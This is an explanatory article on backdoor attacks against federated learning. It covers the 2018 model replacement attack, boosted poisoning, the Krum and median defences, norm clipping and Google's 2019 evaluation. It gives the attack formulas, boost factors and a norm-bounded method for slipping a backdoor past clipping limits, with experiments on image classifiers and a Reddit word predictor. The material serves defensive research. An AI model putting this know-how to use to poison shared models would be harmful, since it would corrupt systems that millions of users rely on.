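# Backdoor attacks on federated learning: whether model replacement works in practice, and the defences that followed

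## What federated learning is and what a backdoor in it would do

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay with many separate owners. Each owner, or client, trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends back only the resulting change. A central server merges the changes and sends out the improved model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) at Google named the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They had phones in mind, because people's photos and typed messages make good training data but few people want to upload them. Google later used the method for next-word prediction in Gboard, its Android keyboard, and Apple used it for speech recognition in Siri. Groups of hospitals and banks have trained models on medical records and payment data in the same way.

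In federated learning, the server never sees the clients' data or how a client computed its change to the model, so an attacker who controls a client can send back any change they like. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues argued in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018) that a single such client can plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only on inputs the attacker chooses while the model otherwise works normally. Whether this works in a real system depends on the details of training.

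### One round on a phone keyboard

A next-word predictor guesses the word a person is about to type. *Federated Evaluation of On-device Personalization* (2019) describes the one in Gboard, which had a vocabulary of 10,000 words and 1.4 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A client's change to this model is a list of 1.4 million small corrections, one for each parameter.

Training proceeds in rounds. A phone checks in with the server only while it is charging, idle and on unmetered wi-fi, so that training does not disturb its owner. The server picks some of the available phones. *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (Zhang, Ramage and colleagues, 2023) reports hundreds to thousands, and a Japanese keyboard model used 6,500. Each chosen phone downloads the current global model and trains it on its owner's typing in small batches. For each batch, it compares the model's guesses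 with the words the person typed and slightly adjusts every parameter in the direction that would have improved those guesses. After one or more passes over the data, the phone has a local model that fits its owner a little better than the global model did. It subtracts the global model from the local one and sends the server the difference, called its update. Some phones lose power or wi-fi during the round, and the server carries on without them. It averages the updates it receives, adds the average to the global model and begins the next round with the result.

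The averaging rule, federated averaging, looks like this:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_{k \in S_t} \frac{n_k}{n}\,\Delta_k \qquad\text{where}\qquad \Delta_k = w^{k}_{t+1} - w_t$$

Here $w_t$ is the list of parameters of the global model at the start of round $t$, and $S_t$ is the set of clients the server selected. Client $k$ finishes training with the local model $w^{k}_{t+1}$, so $\Delta_k$ is its update. Client $k$ has $n_k$ training examples, and $n$ is the total over all the selected clients. If three phones hold 100, 300 and 600 examples, their updates get weights of 10, 30 and 60 per cent. McMahan and colleagues instead took a weighted average of the local models, which gives the same result because the weights add up to one.

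Federated averaging relies on every client starting a round from the same parameters, $w_t$. McMahan and colleagues showed why this matters by training two digit recognisers on separate sets of 600 images and averaging their parameters. The average was bad when the two had started from different random parameters, but when they had started from the same ones, it fitted the full training set significantly better than either recogniser did.

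Bagdasaryan and colleagues use a variant that ignores how much data each client holds:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \frac{\eta}{K}\sum_{k \in S_t} \Delta_k$$

$K$ is the number of clients in the population, and $\eta$, the global learning rate, sets how far the model moves in each round. If the server selects $m$ clients and sets $\eta = K/m$, the new global model is the plain average of their local models. With 6,500 phones in a round, each update then moves the global model by 1/6,500 of the update's size, so an attacker who sends an update of ordinary size has almost no effect.

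Google has recently changed the design. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao et al., 2026) describes a production system in which phones upload encrypted training data. Servers then train the model inside trusted execution environments, sealed hardware that decrypts the data only for programs published in advance. The 2018 attack and the dispute that followed were based on the older design, in which the phone computes the update.

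### Why honest updates differ

Textbook training assumes that data are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that every batch is a random draw from one common pool. But a phone's data reflect one person's habits, which differ from the average user's. In *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019) model the data as two draws, first of a client and then of an example from that client's own distribution. These distributions can differ in several ways at once. One demographic uses certain emoji that others never do. The same opening words lead to different next words in different regions. In a shared image classifier, kangaroos appear almost only on Australian phones, and parked cars are covered in snow only in some places. Clients also hold very different amounts of data, because some people type far more than others.

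Each phone trains the global model on its owner's data, so honest updates point in different directions. Bagdasaryan and colleagues note that local models tend to overfit their small datasets, drift away from the global model and perform poorly on their own, but averaging balances them out. These differences make attackers harder to detect. An unusual update may come from a malicious phone or from someone who types in two languages and works in a hospital, so a server that discards unusual updates will also exclude some of the people federated learning was meant to learn from.

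### Phones and institutions

Researchers divide federated learning into two settings, cross-device and cross-silo. Cross-device training runs on phones, wearables and other small devices. Avent and colleagues put its scale at up to ten billion clients, of which the server selects between 50 and 5,000 in each round, and they expect each client to help train a given model only about once. Cross-silo training joins between two and a hundred organisations, such as hospitals or banks, and each takes part throughout, according to *Scalability and Performance Evaluation of Federated Learning Frameworks* (2026). The best-known systems in production are cross-device, according to *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice* (2025), which draws on interviews with people who work on cross-silo systems.

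An attacker who controls one hospital out of ten supplies a tenth of the updates in every round and can adjust the attack as training goes on, while an attacker who controls one phone may never get a turn. In the older Google system, the Japanese model trained for 3,000 rounds over 38 days. Of the 35.5 million phones that were available at some point, Daly and colleagues count 8.5 million that contributed. With 6,500 places in each round, each contributing phone had a little over two turns on average.

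A cross-device attacker needs many phones, because the share of phones they control largely determines how many malicious updates a round contains. If one phone in a thousand were malicious and the server chose at random, a round of 6,500 would include six or seven malicious phones on average. Selection is not quite random, though. In the older system, phones that were available more often or at unpopular hours were more likely to be selected, so an attacker's share of a round could exceed their share of phones.

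### What secure aggregation hides

An update can reveal a user's private data even though the data stay on the phone. Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2016) point out in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* that, in common language models, each word in the vocabulary has at least one parameter that changes only if the user typed that word. Anyone who sees a single user's update can therefore list the words that user typed by reading its non-zero entries.

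The server does not need to see individual updates, because the averaging formula uses only their sum. Secure aggregation is a cryptographic protocol that reveals only that sum to the server. Suppose phone A has to report 5 and phone B has to report 7. They privately agree on a random number, say 40, called a mask. A adds it and sends 45, while B subtracts it and sends −33. The server adds the two and gets 12, the correct total, without seeing the 5 or the 7. In the real protocol, every pair of phones shares a mask for every entry of the update, and the arithmetic wraps around at a fixed limit so that each masked number looks random. The server can still learn that someone in the group typed a certain word, but not who.

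If a phone drops out, its masks don't cancel, which would make the sum wrong. Each phone therefore gives the others encrypted fragments of its secrets beforehand, and the server can rebuild the missing masks from enough fragments. Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2017), in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning*, proved that privacy holds whichever phones drop out. With about a thousand users and a million 16-bit numbers per update, their protocol sends 1.73 times as much data as sending the updates unprotected.

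Secure aggregation also protects attackers. A server that receives only the sum of the updates cannot detect an unusual one or trace it to a phone. Bagdasaryan and colleagues rely heavily on this point when they argue that anomaly detection cannot protect federated learning. The point matters less where the operator does not use secure aggregation. According to Zhang and colleagues, as of 2023 Google's service combined updates immediately and used access controls to prevent anyone from seeing individual ones, but it used secure aggregation only for some models. Where a system relies on access controls alone, software could examine or limit each update before averaging without any person reading it.

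### What a backdoor does

A model's main task is what its makers want it to do, and they measure it by ordinary accuracy. For a keyboard, that is how often the predicted word is the one the person types. An attacker who plants a backdoor adds a second task. A backdoored keyboard would suggest sensible words except after one particular phrase, when it would suggest a word the attacker chose, perhaps an advertisement. Backdoor accuracy, which many papers call the attack success rate, is the share of targeted inputs on which the model gives the attacker's output. The attacker wants both accuracies to be high.

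An untargeted attack aims to make the model worse everywhere or to stop training from settling on a good model. A large enough loss would show up in ordinary accuracy, but Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, warn that an untargeted attack can also go undetected for a long time. A backdoor hardly affects ordinary accuracy, because the test set is unlikely to contain enough of the attacker's chosen inputs to change the average much. Avent and colleagues remark that if the targeted feature occurs in every test example, a backdoor becomes an untargeted attack, even if the attacker didn't intend it.

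An adversarial example is an input altered to make a finished model err, such as a photograph whose pixels have been changed so slightly that a person sees no difference but the model misclassifies it. It exploits the boundaries the model has already learned between categories, whereas a backdoor attack changes those boundaries during training.

Backdoors differ in what triggers them. In the standard example, an attacker wants an image classifier to label green cars as birds. One method is to add a small visual mark to training pictures of green cars and label them as birds, so that the finished model misclassifies a green car only when someone has added the mark to the picture. Bagdasaryan and colleagues call this a pixel-pattern backdoor, and Shejwalkar and colleagues call it an artificial backdoor. The other method is to teach the model that all green cars are birds, with no mark, so that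 ordinary users trigger the backdoor with ordinary photographs. This is called a semantic backdoor, and its trigger can also be a phrase in a text.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues consider pixel patterns strictly weaker than adversarial examples, because the attacker has to both interfere with training and alter the input, when altering the input would have been enough. This seems right about what the attacker needs, but it understates the convenience of a fixed mark that works on many pictures. Semantic backdoors have a different weakness in federated learning, because honest clients also have correctly labelled pictures of green cars and so train against the backdoor in every round, whereas no honest client has pictures with the attacker's mark. In *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019), Sun, Kairouz and colleagues included this effect in their experiments by giving honest clients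 correctly labelled examples of the targeted inputs, which earlier work had not done.

### Poisoned data and poisoned updates

In data poisoning, an attacker changes only a client's training examples, by typing chosen phrases into a keyboard or relabelling pictures, and the client's software trains on them as usual. In model poisoning, the attacker controls the client completely, for example through malware on the phone, and can change the training procedure, rewrite the update before sending it and adapt from one round to the next. Model replacement, the 2018 attack, is model poisoning in which the attacker enlarges the update enough that it still has an effect after averaging. Norm clipping, which Sun and colleagues tested in 2019, shrinks any update longer than a set limit.

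Poisoned data always produce an altered update, so data poisoning is a special case of model poisoning. Avent and colleagues conjecture that model poisoning is provably stronger, but they knew of no formal proof. They also note that an attacker may be able to poison the data on far more clients than could be taken over outright. Gboard's older system required a token from each phone attesting to the integrity of its software. This measure against botnets addresses hijacked phones but not what people type. Google's new design goes further. Phones upload only data, so attackers have no update to tamper with and are left with data poisoning.

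There is some disagreement about what counts as success. Bagdasaryan and colleagues count an attack as successful if the global model shows high backdoor accuracy for a single round, because a security hole is dangerous even if somebody patches it later. This standard seems too lenient for a phone keyboard, because the half-trained models sent to phones between rounds don't make suggestions to users. Only a finished model does, after evaluation, a live comparison with its predecessor and a gradual release. If honest updates have worn the backdoor away by then, it has harmed nobody. However, Bagdasaryan and colleagues expect training to continue throughout a model's deployment, which would give an attacker repeated chances. Experiments need to establish whether a few malicious clients can plant a backdoor that works, lasts and goes unnoticed.

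## The 2018 model replacement attack

Bagdasaryan and colleagues posted their attack in July 2018 and published it at AISTATS, a machine-learning conference, in 2020. They first tried data poisoning, which did not work because averaging cancelled most of the malicious update and later rounds soon wiped out what was left. The attacker had to be selected often, and even then the backdoor took hold slowly, so they turned to model replacement.

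### Solving the averaging formula for the attacker

In the averaging rule that Bagdasaryan and colleagues use, the server multiplies the sum of the updates by $\eta/K$. Suppose one selected client, $a$, is malicious and wants the next global model to be $X$, a model that contains a backdoor. Putting $X$ in place of $w_{t+1}$, and writing the attacker's update separately from the honest ones, gives

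$$X = w_t + \frac{\eta}{K}\Big(\Delta_a + \sum_{k \neq a} \Delta_k\Big)$$

The attacker can solve this for the update to send:

$$\Delta_a = \frac{K}{\eta}\,(X - w_t) - \sum_{k \neq a} \Delta_k \;\approx\; \frac{K}{\eta}\,(X - w_t)$$

The exact solution requires the attacker to know what update every honest client is about to send. The approximation drops these updates, assuming that they nearly cancel out. This is a fair assumption late in training, when the model has learned what the clients have in common and each update mostly reflects the peculiarities of one client's data, so the updates point in different directions. In early rounds, all the clients' data push the model the same way, towards frequent words or basic shapes, and the updates add up to a large change. With the approximation, the attacker only needs to train $X$, subtract the current global model and multiply the difference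 by $K/\eta$, the boost factor.

A one-parameter model illustrates the arithmetic. Ten clients have equal weight, the parameter is 1.00, and the attacker wants to change it to 1.20. If the nine honest updates cancel out, an ordinary update of 0.20 from the attacker would move the parameter only to 1.02, because the ten changes are averaged. The attacker therefore submits 2.00, which makes the average change 0.20 and moves the parameter to 1.20. If each honest client instead submits 0.10, the average change is 0.29 and the parameter overshoots to 1.29. An attacker who knew this beforehand would submit 1.10 to reach exactly 1.20.

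Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues had already proved the general version in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (2017). If a server combines updates by any weighted sum, a single participant who knows the other updates can make the result whatever they like. Their concern was that machines that fail or are compromised during distributed training could prevent the model from learning. Bagdasaryan and colleagues wanted the model to keep working, and its convergence allowed them to carry out the attack without knowing the other updates.

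To make $X$, the attacker trains the current global model on a mixture of ordinary and backdoor examples, so that $X$ stays accurate on other inputs. The boost factor does not have to be exact. On a word predictor where full replacement takes a factor of 100, smaller factors still produced high backdoor accuracy, and larger ones did not break the model. An attacker who knows neither $K$ nor $\eta$ can therefore use a rough guess.

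### Two experiments

Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested the attack on an image classifier and a word predictor.

| | CIFAR-10 images | Reddit posts |
|---|---|---|
| Clients | 100 | 83,293 |
| Selected per round | 10 | 100 |
| Parameters in the model | 2.7 million | 10 million |
| Global learning rate $\eta$ | 1 | 800 |
| Boost factor | 100 | 100 |

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. The 100 clients shared its 50,000 training images unevenly, each with more of some classes than of others. The attacker wanted the model to label certain cars as birds: green cars (30 images in the collection), cars with racing stripes (21) or cars in front of a vertically striped wall (12). For each type, the attacker trained on all but three of the images, and the honest clients had none. Backdoor accuracy was the share of 1,000 rotated and cropped versions of the three remaining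 images that the model labelled as birds. Three photographs are weak evidence about green cars in general, although the variations rule out simple memorisation of the training pictures.

For word prediction, each client was a Reddit user with between 150 and 500 posts in November 2017, and the average was 247. The backdoor was meant to make the model complete certain phrases with words the attacker chose, such as "delicious" after "pasta from Astoria is" and "Bing" after "search online using". On ordinary text, the model predicted the exact next word only about one time in five, so a backdoor that works every time is far more reliable than the model's ordinary predictions.

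The boost factor is 100 in both experiments, but for different reasons. On Reddit, $K/\eta$ is about 100 because the server takes a plain average of 100 updates. On CIFAR-10 the server selects only ten clients but, with $\eta = 1$, multiplies the sum of their updates by 1/100. Each round therefore moves the global model only a tenth of the way towards the average of the ten local models, and the attacker needs a boost of 100 instead of the ten that a plain average would require. This setting also weakens the honest updates that follow, which probably helps the backdoor last.

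### One malicious round

In the main test, a single malicious client took part in one round, followed by 95 rounds of honest training. Backdoor accuracy immediately rose to almost 100 per cent on both images and text, and ordinary accuracy did not fall. Data poisoning by a single client in one round failed to plant the backdoor. One malicious update could also plant backdoors for all ten trigger sentences at once. Each worked at least 90 per cent of the time, and ordinary accuracy fell by less than one per cent.

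Afterwards the backdoors gradually faded. The striped-wall backdoor lasted longer than the green-car one, perhaps because green cars look more like the cars in honest clients' data. Among the sentence backdoors, those with a common opening or a rare ending faded fastest. "Like driving Jeep" was one of the weakest, and it still worked more than 20 rounds later.

On CIFAR-10 the backdoor accuracy fell soon after the attack, then rose again without further help from the attacker. Bagdasaryan and colleagues explain this by the attacker's small training steps, which leave $X$ close to the old global model and surrounded by models without the backdoor. Honest clients take larger steps, so the next rounds move the model away from $X$, but it has already shifted in the backdoor's direction and tends to settle on a model that includes the backdoor. The word predictor's backdoor accuracy did not dip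 in this way. About 94 per cent of its parameters are embeddings, lists of numbers that represent individual words, and a client changes only the embeddings of words its owner has used. Honest updates therefore rarely change the parameters behind a trigger phrase that few people write. Later attackers deliberately designed backdoors to last.

How long a backdoor lasts depends on when it is planted as well as on its wording. In very early rounds, honest updates are large and quickly overwrite it. In a run of 10,000 rounds, backdoors planted after the first thousand, as the model was converging, tended to stay for a long time. However, a client cannot choose when the server selects it. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) describes model replacement as highly effective but less realistic in practical systems because it assumes a stronger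 attacker, and adds that a lone attacker's backdoor may vanish over later rounds.

The pixel-pattern backdoor, which uses a small added mark to make the model classify any picture as a bird, also worked. Data poisoning reached only 10 per cent accuracy on the same task, no better than guessing. But the attacker needed 20,000 ordinary images to train the backdoor, equal to two-fifths of the CIFAR-10 training set. With fewer, the attacker's model classified nearly every image as a bird.

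### How many clients the attacker needs

An attacker who controls more clients is selected in more rounds. Bagdasaryan and colleagues varied the malicious share of the population and averaged the backdoor accuracy over 100 rounds. On CIFAR-10, an attacker with 1 per cent of the clients did as well as a data-poisoning attacker with 20 per cent. That experiment had 100 clients, so 1 per cent was a single client. With ten clients selected in each round, it would take part about every ten rounds and could renew the backdoor each time. The result therefore applies to a frequent participant and is little evidence about a phone that takes part once.

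On Reddit, an attacker controlling 0.01 per cent of the clients, or eight in 80,000, reached an average backdoor accuracy of 50 per cent. If the server selects clients at random, those eight fill on average one of the 10,000 places in 100 rounds, and more than a third of the time they fill none. The 50 per cent therefore depends heavily on whether, and how early, one of the eight was selected.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues give two inconsistent figures for how many clients data poisoning needs to match model replacement on the same task. They give 400 of 80,000 clients (0.5 per cent) in their introduction and 2.5 per cent, or about 2,000 clients, in their results. Model replacement needs 50 times fewer clients by the first figure and 250 times fewer by the second. The gap is large either way, but the exact ratio is uncertain.

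For systems such as Google's new design, which leave attackers only data poisoning, the poor results for data poisoning are the relevant ones.

### Whether the attacker must take part in every round

Four months after the first version of the model replacement paper, *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* (Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2018), later published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2019, described another attack that relies on boosting. Its aim was to poison a model that was still far from converged. In every round, the malicious client trained the current global model to misclassify one chosen example, then multiplied the resulting change by the number of clients to make up for the averaging.

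Their main experiment used Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothes and shoes. Ten clients held similar random shares of the data, and all took part in every round for up to 40 rounds. One malicious client tried to make the model label a particular image of a sandal as a sneaker. After the third round the global model made this mistake with high confidence, and it still went on to reach good overall accuracy. Adding 1,000 mislabelled copies of the sandal to the malicious client's data, without boosting, had no effect.

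The target here is much narrower than in the CIFAR-10 experiment, where the attacker wanted the model to misclassify pictures it had never seen. When the attacker targeted ten pictures instead of one, the basic attack succeeded but lowered the model's overall accuracy. On a second dataset, census records from which the model predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000, attacking even a single target lowered accuracy from 84.8 to around 80 per cent.

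Bhagoji and colleagues reduced this damage by having the attacker train on ordinary data as well, and by boosting only the part of the update that causes the misclassification. Model replacement boosts the whole update, including whatever the malicious client has learned from its ordinary data. Bhagoji and colleagues write that it is therefore ineffective before the model has converged, though they report no experiment testing this. Bagdasaryan and colleagues maintain that it works in any round, but better near convergence. In their own results, a backdoor inserted in an early round appears but soon disappears, which narrows the disagreement.

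The larger difference is how often the attacker must take part. In the Fashion-MNIST experiment, the malicious client was present throughout and could reintroduce the misclassification in every round. By comparing successive global models and allowing for its own contribution, it could also estimate what the other nine clients had sent, and assume they would send much the same next time. Model replacement drops these updates from the formula. Using the estimate raised the model's confidence in the wrong label from 0.63 to 0.82 at the second step, though by the fourth step the attack was almost as strong without it. The estimate helped only when the attacker trained from the point where it expected the honest updates to take the model. Subtracting the estimate from the finished update, as the exact formula suggests, gave worse results.

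Model replacement was designed for a client that may get only one turn. Bhagoji and colleagues came closer to that situation in a further test with 100 clients, ten of which the server chose at random each round. Training lasted at most 50 rounds, so the one malicious client could expect about five turns. The misclassification was absent in some rounds when only honest clients took part, but by the end of training the attack had succeeded and the model had converged. Their attacker can therefore miss rounds as long as it gets later turns. This fits a group of hospitals that all train throughout much better than a population of phones that each take part once or twice.

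### Krum and the median

If the weakness lies in averaging, the server could combine updates in some other way. Blanchard and colleagues designed a rule called Krum for this purpose in 2017, to cope with participants who may send anything at all, which computer scientists call Byzantine. Krum selects the one update that lies closest to its neighbours and discards the rest. With $n$ updates, of which the server expects at most $f$ to be malicious, each update gets a score:

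$$s(i) = \sum_{j \in N_i} \lVert \Delta_i - \Delta_j \rVert^2$$

Here $N_i$ is the set of the $n - f - 2$ updates nearest to update $i$. The update with the lowest score becomes the change to the global model. Blanchard and colleagues proved that training still converges if $n$ is greater than $2f + 2$ and the honest updates are independent draws from one distribution that do not vary too much.

Krum stops a boosted update, which lies far from all the others. But since the server no longer averages, the attacker has no reason to boost. Suppose the server receives five updates to a single parameter, four honest ones of −1.0, −0.4, 0.5 and 1.2, and a malicious one of 0.1. With $f = 1$, each score is the sum of the squared distances to the two nearest neighbours. The honest updates score 1.57, 0.61, 0.65 and 1.70, and the malicious one scores 0.41, so Krum selects the malicious update because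 its score is lowest. Honest updates scatter because people's data differ, so a malicious update that stays near the current global model falls in the middle of them, and in a model with millions of parameters, a small change is enough to hold a backdoor.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested Krum with 1,000 clients in a round and found that an attacker who controlled a tiny fraction of them was very likely to supply the update Krum chose. The attacker's model then became the global model, so the attack was easier against Krum than against averaging. Krum also exposes one client's whole update to everyone who receives the next global model, and it needs access to individual updates, which secure aggregation hides.

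They blame the failure on differences between clients' data, which break Krum's assumptions. The experiments of Bhagoji and colleagues suggest this is only part of the explanation, because Krum also failed when their clients had similar data. It chose the malicious update in 26 of 40 rounds, with a boost factor of only two, and the global model stayed accurate. Krum's proof concerns whether the model converges to something useful, and a backdoored model is still useful for nearly everything, so an attack can succeed without contradicting the proof.

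Another alternative to averaging is the median. For each parameter, the server sorts the clients' changes and uses the middle one, so an enormous value has no more influence than one slightly above the middle. Bagdasaryan and colleagues agree that this protects against model replacement, but object that it reduces accuracy. With no attack, their word predictor reached 16.2 per cent accuracy with the median and 19.3 per cent with averaging. The embeddings probably account for some of this loss. If fewer than half of a round's clients have used a word, the median change to its embedding is zero, so the model learns nothing about that word in that round.

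Bhagoji and colleagues found that the median did not always protect the model either. Their malicious client, one of ten and present in every round, got the sandal misclassified with a confidence close to 0.9 in 11 of 14 rounds without boosting its update. It needed to change the model's classification of only one image. The attack on the median failed when they also required the malicious client's own model to stay accurate enough that a server checking it would see nothing wrong.

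### Suspicious updates and limits on length

Bagdasaryan and colleagues also trained their attack to look normal to a server that checks individual updates for anomalies, by penalising the attacker's model during training for whatever the detector measures. Even a simple accuracy check would have hurt honest clients in their image experiment. Over 100 rounds late in training, when the global model was 91 per cent accurate, 28 of the 100 clients at least once sent a model no better than guessing because their own data were so lopsided.

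A server can limit the length of every update without deciding which clients are malicious. Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested this defence, called norm clipping, with random noise added to the average. The combination comes from differential privacy, a method for hiding any one person's contribution. The server sends the limit to all clients, so the attacker knows it and boosts its update only as far as it allows. With 1,000 clients in a round, the attack still worked when at least 50 of them (5 per cent) were malicious. A limit tight enough or noise strong enough to stop the attack also greatly reduced the model's ordinary accuracy. The limit weakened the attack more than the noise did. Even with noise of 0.1, ten times the level used when varying the limit, the backdoor worked a quarter of the time.

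Their measurements help explain why the number of malicious clients matters so much here. For "pasta from Astoria is delicious", a malicious update with a boost of 80 had a length of 53.3, so the backdoor requires the global model to move by about 0.67. If the server takes a plain average of 1,000 updates, one attacker would need an update about 667 long to achieve that alone. The noise tests limited updates to a length of 15. Fifty attackers dividing the work would need only 13.3 each, which is within the limit. If the sentence ends in the rarer word "palatable", each would need 22.4, which exceeds it. This agrees with the experiment, where five of the ten trigger sentences dropped out of the noise tests because their backdoors exceeded the limit.

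Bagdasaryan and colleagues call 5 per cent a realistic threat, since federated learning is meant to work with untrusted devices, but it is 500 times the share that was enough on Reddit without clipping. An attacker who controlled 1 per cent of all phones would have about ten in a round of 1,000, and would almost never have the 50 needed to reach 5 per cent. The malicious share is also central to the 2019 work of Sun and colleagues, who viewed clipping much more favourably.

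## The 2019 Google test of model replacement

In 2019 three researchers at Google and an intern from Cornell University tested whether model replacement works under more realistic conditions. Sun and colleagues presented the results at a federated learning workshop at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. One of them, Brendan McMahan, had led the work that introduced federated averaging. The team kept the attack, including the boost, much as Bagdasaryan and colleagues had described it, but changed the setting.

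Their server weights each update by the amount of data behind it, so the boost factor is

$$\beta = \frac{\sum_{k \in S_t} n_k}{\eta\, n_a}$$

where $n_a$ is the number of examples on the attacker's client. Here $\eta$ multiplies the weighted average directly, so $\eta = 1$ means that the server adopts the average in full. With $\eta = 1$ and 30 clients of about 100 images each, $\beta$ is about 30. If several attackers land in the same round, they divide the update evenly among themselves.

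### Honest clients with correctly labelled examples

In the 2018 image experiment, only the attacker had training pictures with the backdoor feature. Bagdasaryan and colleagues wrote that the attack still succeeds if honest clients hold similar pictures, but the model forgets the backdoor faster. Sun and colleagues used this harder case as their standard setup, since a real attacker cannot prevent other clients from having pictures of green cars.

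The Google researchers used EMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters that records who wrote each one. They took digits written by 3,383 people, about 100 images each, and treated each writer as one client. The clients' data therefore differed because people's handwriting differs, and the researchers did not have to divide the data artificially.

The attacker wanted the model to read 7s as 1s, but only the 7s of certain chosen writers. Thirty target writers supply about 300 images. This is hard to teach because the model has to treat one person's 7 differently from another's, and honest clients train against it in every round because they hold correctly labelled 7s. The target writers are also ordinary users. With 30 of them in the population, at least one would take part in just under a quarter of rounds, training the model on the same images the attacker has mislabelled, but with the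 correct labels.

### How often attackers turn up

The server selects $m$ clients at random in each round. If a share $\alpha$ of all users is malicious, a round contains $m\alpha$ attackers on average. With 113 malicious users (3.3 per cent) and 30 places, that comes to 30 × 113 / 3,383, or almost exactly one. With 11 malicious users (0.33 per cent) it comes to a tenth, so an attacker appears about once in ten rounds. The same shares give very different numbers in larger rounds:

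| Malicious share | Users out of 3,383 | Attackers per round of 30 | Attackers per round of 1,000, in a large population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3% | 113 | 1.0 | 33 |
| 1% | 34 | 0.3 | 10 |
| 0.33% | 11 | 0.1 | 3.3 |

With 113 malicious users, rounds contain one attacker on average, but random selection leaves about 36 per cent of rounds with none, 38 per cent with exactly one, and the rest with two or more. Sun and colleagues call this the random sampling attack. They compared it with a fixed-frequency attack, in which a single attacker appears every $1/(m\alpha)$ rounds, the kind of schedule they attribute to both of the 2018 papers on boosted attacks. The two attacks performed similarly, though the fixed schedule was slightly more effective. They used it for the remaining tests, partly to favour the attacker and partly because it makes the effect of each malicious round easier to see on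 a graph.

### Clipping an update

The simplest defence against a boosted update is to ignore any update longer than a threshold $M$. Length here means the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squares of all the entries. An attacker who knows the threshold will never exceed it, and Sun and colleagues assume that the attacker does know it. Against such an attacker, discarding long updates and shortening them come to the same thing, so they analyse the second, norm clipping:

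$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k \in S_t} \frac{\Delta_k}{\max\left(1,\ \lVert \Delta_k \rVert_2 / M\right)}$$

If an update is shorter than $M$, the denominator is 1 and the update doesn't change. If it is longer, the server divides every entry by the same number, which reduces the update's length to $M$ without changing its direction. For example, if $M$ is 2.5, an update of (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (1.5, 2).

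If the server discards long updates, it loses everything the honest clients who sent them have learned, whereas clipping keeps a shortened version of each update.

In the earlier example with one parameter, ten clients had equal weight, and the attacker sent an update of 2.00 to move the parameter from 1.00 to 1.20. With a limit of 0.30, the server cuts that update to 0.30, which moves the average by 0.03. If the other nine updates cancel out, the parameter goes to 1.03 instead of 1.20, so the limit reduces the attacker's influence by 85 per cent. The honest updates of 0.10 are below the limit and pass through unchanged.

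An attacker who added 0.03 in every round would pass 1.20 in the seventh if honest clients with the right labels did not counteract the shift. If each of the nine honest clients sends an update that would undo half of the shift so far, together they remove 45 per cent of it in each round. Once the shift reaches about 0.067, they remove 0.03 a round, as much as the attacker adds, and the parameter stops rising near 1.07.

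The limit also changes which number matters to the attacker. Without clipping, a single boosted update can replace the model however large the round is, so the attacker mainly needs to be present. With clipping, each attacker can move the global model by at most $M/m$, and a round contains $m\alpha$ attackers on average. Together they can move it by at most

$$m\alpha \cdot \frac{M}{m} = \alpha M$$

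in an average round. The size of the round cancels out, leaving the malicious share multiplied by the limit. A server operator controls only the second of these.

### An attack that stays within the limit

An attacker could send an over-long update and let the server shorten it, but this wastes the opportunity. The shortened update points towards a backdoored model and stops far short of it, and a model a small part of the way there need not contain the backdoor at all. Sun and colleagues therefore gave their attacker a better method, the norm-bounded attack. It looks from the start for the best backdoored model within reach:

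$$w^* = \arg\min_{w}\ L(w;\, D_{\text{trn}} \cup D_{\text{mal}}) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert w - w_t \rVert_2 \le \frac{M}{\beta}$$

$L$ is the training error, $D_{\text{trn}}$ is a set of ordinary examples and $D_{\text{mal}}$ is the set of mislabelled ones. The attacker finds $w^*$ by projected gradient descent, which means training in the usual way but moving the model back to the edge of the permitted distance whenever it goes beyond it, then continuing to train. The attacker then sends $\beta(w^* - w_t)$, which is no longer than $M$, so clipping does not change it.

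With a boost factor of 30, the limits of 3, 5 and 10 that Sun and colleagues tested leave the attacker a distance of 0.1, 0.17 and 0.33 in which to find a backdoored model. (Their printed formula for clipping adds up the updates without dividing by their number, but these distances only make sense if the server averages.)

The attack assumes that the attacker has ordinary training data as well as the mislabelled images, which Sun and colleagues concede may be hard to obtain in practice. It also assumes that the attacker knows the limit, which favours the attacker. The attacker's knowledge also matters for later defences, such as FLAME, that filter out suspicious updates.

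### Sevens read as ones

The model was a small image classifier with two convolutional layers that detect local patterns such as strokes, one pooling layer that condenses their output, and two dense layers that use the result to choose a digit. Each selected client trained on its own images five times, in batches of 20.

Sun and colleagues began with 30 target writers. They tested the unconstrained attack and the norm-bounded attack, with a norm limit of 10, when 3.3 per cent and 0.33 per cent of clients were malicious. The backdoor's success depended largely on this share and fell away as the share dropped below 1 per cent. They conclude that an attacker needs a large number of compromised clients even when the server has no defence.

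The 1 per cent threshold applies to rounds of 30 users, in which it means an attacker is selected about once every three or four rounds. Sun and colleagues say that a realistic mobile system might have 10 million users or more and select between 100 and 1,000 in each round. In rounds of 1,000, an attacker who controls 0.1 per cent of users would have one selected per round on average. Boosting makes up for averaging over more users, so the threshold for an undefended system would probably be lower in these larger rounds. Even so, 0.1 per cent of 10 million users is 10,000 compromised phones.

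They then tested 10, 20, 30 and 50 target writers, with a limit of 10. The backdoor became harder to plant as the number of target writers grew. They suggest this is because a model of fixed size has less room to learn many exceptions while keeping its ordinary accuracy, and because more targets mean more honest clients with correct labels for the targeted images. The experiment changes both factors at once, so it can't show how much each contributes.

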